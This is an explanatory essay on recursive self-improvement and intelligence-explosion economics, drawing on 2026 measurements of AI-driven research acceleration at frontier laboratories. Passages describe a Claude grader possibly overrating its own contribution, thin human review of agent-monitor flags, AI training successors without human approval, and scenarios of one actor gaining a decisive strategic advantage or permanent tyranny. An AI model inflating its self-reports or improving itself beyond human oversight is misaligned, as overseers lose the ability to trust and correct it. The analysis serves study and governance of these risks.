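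In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a loop that meets both conditions. He imagined AI taking over the work behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing speeds. Each doubling would make the AI work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first took 2 years, the second would take 1 year and the third 6 months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of year four.

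Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The fourth doubling ends at month 45, and after that computing speeds double every 3 months, which is 16-fold growth a year. By the end of year four, speeds have risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite, and by the end of year six they have risen 8,192-fold.

Whether a self-improvement loop reaches a singularity can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Yet if each round doubled capability, the loop would produce 82 doublings in its first five years. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total time is finite and a singularity becomes possible, but only after about a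 hundred years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that surrounds it and gives it tools. But these loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements. Better methods for a model's main training stage take months to yield results. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

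Training time is the most obvious limit on how fast a software explosion could proceed. Eth and Davidson reply that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, a laboratory could use ten times as much effective computing power for its next model and still train it in a third of the time, cutting a two-month run to about 20 days. This is a good reason to think training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. However, it does not show that training time could keep falling forever, and Ord expects it to reach a limit.

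### Phases and ceilings

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Growth would be exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over and research approaches machine speed, the generation time would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability would level off as it approaches a ceiling.

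Several limits could set that ceiling. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks may fall far short of the best possible software for the same chips. Training data contains little about skills that people rarely put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts about the world, and could still lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would end in near-omniscience.

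Eth and Davidson accept that AI ability must have a ceiling but see no reason for it to lie just above human ability, since humans were only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. The first AI able to automate AI research will also probably use far more computation in training than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that better software could greatly reduce the computation needed.

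A non-singular explosion could still be dangerous. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability, unless AI sped up their work as well.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort before AI takes over the research, assuming that humans and AI face the same diminishing returns. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

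Computer chess has an unusually long and detailed record. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. They measured how much less computing power each version needed to play as well as earlier ones. Tadepalli, who compares their work with later studies, gives their central estimate of the returns as 0.83. Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied both vision and language models. Eth and Davidson collected further results from Epoch AI, the organisation that tracks AI progress and where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did their research.

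| Field | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
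| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |

Most central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges extend below one. At the chess estimate, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as much research as the last, and progress slows. At Epoch's estimate for vision, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much, and progress accelerates.

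Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software was 1 to 4. They raised the measured values because laboratories can combine better training with other improvements, such as better prompting and tools, and because efficiency figures miss new abilities. They suggested that each of these factors might as much as double the estimate, though this was a judgement rather than a measurement. They then cut the range to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed computing power, since all the historical progress happened while researchers were getting more chips every year. Self-improvement would clearly fizzle out at the low end of that range and clearly run away at the high end.

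Erdil and colleagues point out a deeper problem with the data, which is that nobody knows which researchers to count. For chess, the count might include only the few people who work on the best programs, or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, and faster growth in effort means lower estimated returns. They also found that in many cases no measure of research effort made the equation fit the data better. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that experiments would settle more than further analysis of these data.

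Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period, however accurate, can establish whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on how returns behave at every later level of capability. For example, a measure of capability that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would look like the start of a singularity. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite.

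Whether self-improvement appears to run away also depends on the scale used to measure it. METR, an organisation that tests AI, times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" could in principle become infinite if a model learned to do every kind of task in the test with perfect reliability. Ord points out that the model might still be poor at creative work or at learning from a few examples.

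### Two requirements instead of one

Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate is the newest, and it uses two measures of progress instead of one. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but the work can't proceed until people finish the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

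He estimates that software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, meaning that the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives returns of 1.07. If efficiency had grown only 1.8-fold a year, returns would be about 0.7.

The estimated returns for capability are much higher, at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli derived this figure from METR's time horizons, estimating that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. But this assumes that AI research consists of tasks like METR's, differing mainly in length. If choosing a promising research direction is hard for AI for a reason other than length, longer horizons on software tasks would not let AI do it, and the figure would be too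 high.

When Tadepalli varied all his inputs across their plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. This figure describes how often they hold across inputs he chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it isn't the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the cases in the fifth with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

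*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the threshold by how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The paper estimates that each additional point requires roughly 15% more efficiency. It puts the returns to research at about one, so a 15% gain in efficiency requires about 15% more cumulative research. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% to offset the additional research needed for the next. The paper's rough estimate of the current gain is 9%, which is below the threshold but rising.

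They also expect temporary growth spurts. Suppose training a model needs two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double. Some parts of the work are also already near their limits. For example, a program that uses chips at 50% of their potential can at most double its efficiency. Progress might therefore accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the parts holding it back.

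### The computing bottleneck

A laboratory needs computing power to run experiments as well as to run AI researchers. If it gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experimental results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe the problem using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power when σ is above 1, but the scarcer input eventually limits progress when σ is below 1.

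Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight. If K is research computing power and L is labour, their formula becomes:

research output = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much labour raises output to 1.8, and a thousand times as much raises it to just under 2, which is the limit however much labour is added. If σ were 2 instead, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 30-fold.

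In the standard model with σ below 1, AI labour eventually stops adding anything. Progress could then run away only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With σ above 1, the condition is still that λ must exceed β.

One paper tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If firms responded by buying far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest that one can replace the other. The estimate was 2.58, which is high enough for runaway self-improvement to be possible.

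They then changed one assumption, counting the number of near-full-size experiments a firm could run instead of its raw computing power, because a useful experiment may need more computing power every year as leading models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

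The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the assumption could badly distort the estimate of σ, especially in the version that counts experiments, though a ratio that was wrong but constant would not.

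Eth and Davidson describe several ways to ease the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more promising tests and stop failed ones early.

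The first of these replies works only if useful experiments stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms increase the effective computing power of experiments and of the leading models by the same proportion. If a laboratory uses its efficiency gains to build larger models and must test its ideas at that scale, it can run no more experiments than before. Learning from small experiments avoids this problem, and would help most if AI were better than people at judging which small results will hold at full size.

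A bottleneck can also allow a large one-off gain. In the example above, unlimited labour doubles output because computing power has a weight of one half. With a weight of one tenth and the same σ, output could rise at most tenfold. That would be enough for the decade of progress in a year that Ord describes, though it would not be an intelligence explosion.

### Two sceptics

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the growth assumptions behind such an intelligence explosion are scientifically implausible. He thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

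Several of his reasons correspond to parts of the model. Good ideas become harder to find, so a constant research effort brings ever smaller gains. A process with many necessary parts moves at the speed of its slowest part. Physical limits on chips and energy eventually stop any rapid growth. He also argues that intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, computing power has grown exponentially, while chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate.

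Both sides agree that ideas get harder to find, which is what β measures, but they disagree about whether AI labour would grow fast enough to compensate. Chips show that it could. Their designers have faced increasingly hard problems for decades, yet Eth and Davidson report historical returns to hardware research of about 7. Software may differ, but the chip example means that diminishing returns alone cannot rule out an explosion.

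Ord's work suggests a reply to the point about chess. Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength, are logarithmic. Each gain of 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds of winning grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence, so claims that intelligence is growing exponentially are ambiguous too.

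Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. The estimates of σ leave the computing bottleneck unresolved, and every side accepts that growth must eventually stop. But these points count more against a singularity than against a burst of progress large enough to be dangerous. Such a burst could end well before reaching any physical limit.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) criticises Bostrom's version of the argument, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). If a system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

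Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise too. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year, without exploding. In the standard model, this corresponds to returns of one half if no effort is duplicated. That value is at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed computing power, so this case is possible, but it is one of many.

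His more original argument concerns prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. He imagines an agent that starts with some beliefs and updates them from data by the rules of probability. It could improve its predictions in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
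- It could start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system cannot improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, and that further gains would require mainly faster hardware and better data. He does not claim to have refuted every form of the argument.

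The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but software can be far from them. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. In a sense, laboratories also improve what Benthall calls starting beliefs whenever they design a network that learns more from the same examples. These improvements depend on data, as he says, because laboratories choose the designs by running experiments, but a data centre can produce this data by itself.

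His point about data is stronger. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review attempts to make language models improve themselves and find that most level off quickly. When a model criticises and revises its own answers, for example, the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers are right, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Even the most advanced self-modifying agents rely on tests that people designed. Models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text can also deteriorate, because each generation loses some of the variety in the original data.

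These failures are evidence against runaway improvement in a closed system that improves by thought alone. They are weaker evidence against it in an AI laboratory, where researchers can run a new program and measure whether it is faster. Such feedback is quick and easy to get for this kind of work, but much scarcer for tasks such as judging a political strategy or a war plan. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones keeping up, in which case AI might become vastly better at designing AI while remaining limited in many of the skills that would let it overpower people.

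### Software, chip design and chip production

Self-improving AI could get the hardware that Benthall says it needs by helping people make it. Three loops are possible, and they differ greatly in speed.

In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms for chips the laboratory already has. Each round takes seconds to months. This is the loop that the standard model describes and that a shortage of computing power would hold back.

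In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. The returns have historically been high. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 5 for the graphics processors used in AI between 2006 and 2022, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about five times. They warn that this figure may be too high. Each round takes longer than in software, because the new chips have to be made and installed before they can run the next generation of AI researchers.

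In the chip-production loop, AI helps build more factories, better chip-making machines and the power supply to run the chips. This is the slowest loop, since it depends on construction and on machines that can take many years to develop. Part of it already works, because better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

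A software loop too weak to sustain acceleration on its own could still do so in combination with the slower loops. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above one. With only a software loop of strength 0.6, progress would slow down, but adding economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would keep accelerating. The acceleration would be gradual, because much of it could happen only as new chips became available.

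More chips would also ease the computing bottleneck. In the example with σ at 0.5, unlimited AI labour can raise research output only to twice the amount of computing power, so three times as many chips would allow three times as much research. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is right, then once AI labour is plentiful, the speed of AI progress will depend largely on how fast chips are produced.

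The loops also differ in how much warning they would give. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware. Outsiders can see a new chip factory years before it opens, but a software loop could multiply AI capabilities in a data centre without any new chips.

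## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI probably sped up research at one leading laboratory, Anthropic, during 2026. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. People still direct much of the work at both companies and at OpenAI.

The laboratories also measured different things. A laboratory can measure how much of the work AI does, how much more its researchers produce with AI, or how fast its models improve. Runaway self-improvement depends on how fast the models improve, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

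### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measurement uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

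*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was.

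Claude graded its own contribution and may have overrated it. The rise since February is more reliable than the level, provided the grader made similar errors for both months. But the 26% figure doesn't measure speed, because AI could lead a task and still take as long as a person would.

Human supervision can be thin at this scale. Anthropic's automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of the flagged transcripts.

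OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. Hours are a crude measure because they include time agents spend on failed approaches, so OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

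OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic rated research tasks of every kind, so the figures don't show that DeepMind had automated less than Anthropic.

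### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 60 days of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 6 days and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has run into it because human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

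Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code figures to estimate the effect on research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. He also considered that the true figure might be lower, because AI may speed up routine code more than important code and may use more lines to do the same job.

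Faster researchers still need computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research equals (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

| Quantity at Anthropic, spring 2026 | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day | 8 |
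| Output per researcher, if all code is alike | 2.8 |
| Output per researcher, if AI helps less with important code | 2.3–2.7 |
| The same, if AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8–2.1 |
| Pace of research, with researcher output at 2.8 and no extra computing power | 1.8 |

Kwa's own central estimate for researcher output was about 2.5, and he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

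Code output per engineer has since grown much further, to more than 45 times its 2024 level in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). This makes code output a worse guide to research, because the estimated gain now depends more on how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. At an eightfold increase, this hardly affects Kwa's answer. At 45-fold, the same equations give a gain of about 4 if code substitutes poorly (an elasticity of 0.5) and about 12 if it substitutes well (an elasticity of 2).

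Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tools made them 3 times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth the time. In an earlier METR experiment, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on programming tasks, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since that experiment in early 2025, but its result is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic's staff survey for "mostly capturing vibes".

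### Are the models improving faster?

A better test is whether a laboratory's models are improving faster than before. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

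METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

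*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimate applies mainly to tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

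Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. The public evidence that the index grew is therefore stronger than the public evidence that AI caused most of the growth.

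Under its safety policy, Anthropic crosses a threshold when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In a confidential version, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up but considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

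However, widespread use of AI for coding doesn't guarantee faster progress. DeepMind reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, the senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true. If discoveries are getting harder to make, AI could contribute a great deal while progress merely stays on its old trend. DeepMind may also have sped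 up since it gathered the October data. But the measured trend counts against acceleration, and it is stronger evidence than an executive's general remark.

Laboratories could compare progress more easily if they used the same measure, such as pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures in November and proposed that laboratories use such measures to set common limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures in response. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so it would miss any acceleration from that stage.

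### The AI Futures Project's revised dates

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributing forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

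Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, set out why a doubling of progress could mean that AI researchers are close to full automation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

- Better models come from more training computation and from better software. If only software progress has accelerated, it must have more than doubled to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts its speed-up at 2 to 3 times.
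- Software discoveries need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure is 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, though self-reports are weak evidence. The result also depends heavily on the assumed formula. Under Greenblatt's version, a 3.5-fold gain in labour is enough to double the pace of research. A doubling at Anthropic could therefore mean that its researchers work a few times faster than before, or ten times faster.

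The group's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. "AI 2027" described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The forecasters later moved towards longer timelines, and have now moved back towards shorter ones. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's twofold speed-up came several months ahead of the scenario. On that measure, the original scenario has done better than the longer timelines. But the speed-up is one intermediate step at one company, and nobody can yet score the most important predictions. The forecasts have also moved by years in both directions, so they deserve wide margins of error.

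In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling of progress, mostly from extra AI labour, counts against the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents acceleration. The shortage could still slow progress later, when laboratories have much more AI labour and need to run more experiments to make use of it.

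### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and rules might follow.

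Twenty of the 25 researchers said automating AI research was one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of projects, and eventually runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would come next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. They also disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that would trigger a strong response, though almost all favoured more transparency.

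Respondents also disagreed about whether the public would see the most capable systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Those expecting secrecy pointed to competition and scarce computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computation might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a company would gain more by using it than by selling it. Others said that companies have to raise billions of dollars a year and need products to show investors.

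These counts cannot be generalized to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom declined or did not reply. They found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven more through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

### Has any AI system improved itself?

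In late November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. By his account, systems designed to improve themselves made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. He added that people had come up with every major design advance from 2023 to 2025, and that companies were making progress by using ever more money and chips.

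Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and acknowledges, "We are not there yet." The 2026 measurements are consistent with this. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in any part of its research that it measured. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

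El Louadi's evidence that AI was not accelerating progress has held up much less well. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, only weeks before he finished the paper. His main chart could not have shown it in any case, because the line labelled as observed progress plots expected performance rather than measured results. He calculated it from the growth in training computation with a fixed formula, so the line would have been smooth whatever AI contributed.

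A second chart compares rising research spending with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach the maximum, even if their other abilities are improving faster than before.

El Louadi also expects self-improvement to reduce the human effort and computation that each advance requires, but in the standard growth model progress can accelerate even as advances get harder. A feedback loop also doesn't require full autonomy. It could begin if AI made human researchers ten times as productive, even if people still approved every experiment. His strongest remaining point is about originality. OpenAI's agents did little high-level planning, and coming up with ideas to try may be the hardest part of research to automate.

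### Telling routine assistance from recursive self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, launched a project on recursive self-improvement with an $875,000 grant. At the time, it noted that there were no agreed signals for when such behaviour should trigger closer monitoring. The project aims to set risk thresholds and to plan how to monitor systems that can modify their own behaviour and whom to alert, according to the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, distinguishes routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations of AI systems need stronger safeguards.

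The same model can be a routine tool in one set-up and part of a self-improvement loop in another. A model that fixes a bug when a researcher asks is assisting. If it could choose an experiment, train a successor, judge that the successor was better and hand the research over to it, all without human approval, it would be improving itself recursively. Much of Anthropic's AI-led work lies between these cases, because AI does most of a task that may contribute to the next model, but people supervise it.

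The measures that companies now use would each trigger a warning at a different time. Full autonomy is a clear criterion, but a laboratory that waited for it would act only after people had stopped taking part in the research. Anthropic's twofold threshold could be reached earlier, but applying it requires an estimate of how much acceleration AI caused, and METR could make only a tentative one. A laboratory could also automate nearly all its research without reaching the threshold, if discoveries became harder and progress stayed on trend. Epoch AI rates more than sixty research tasks separately from 0 to 5, which would show which decisions people still make, but not whether the work is speeding up. A regulator would need to know both, as well as whether each new model does the research better than the one before.

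Most of that information is inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It warned that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own risk assessors', so they can verify its safety practices and monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads.

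## Would a lead in self-improving AI make one state militarily dominant?

A state with a large lead in AI could gain a serious military advantage over rivals that have no nuclear weapons. Disarming a nuclear power without suffering retaliation is much harder, and several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt that even superintelligence could make a disarming attack reliable. They are less confident about what would happen if a state gained its lead faster than rivals could react.

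In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state, company or AI system to dominate the world. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out, technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

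*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue many adversaries but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not. The paper suggests that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But the Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the population they were fighting, so the comparison is weak evidence of what technology can do alone.

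A strategic monopoly could lead to permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe. Even a failed attempt to gain one could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### From software to usable force

An AI system that designs a better weapon has completed only the first of several stages.

| Stage | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Comparing designs, running simulations, writing code | Experiments to measure unknown physical facts |
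| Testing | Planning trials, analysing results | Flights, sea trials and live firing |
| Production | Designing factories, managing suppliers, paperwork | Building plants, making machine tools, obtaining materials |
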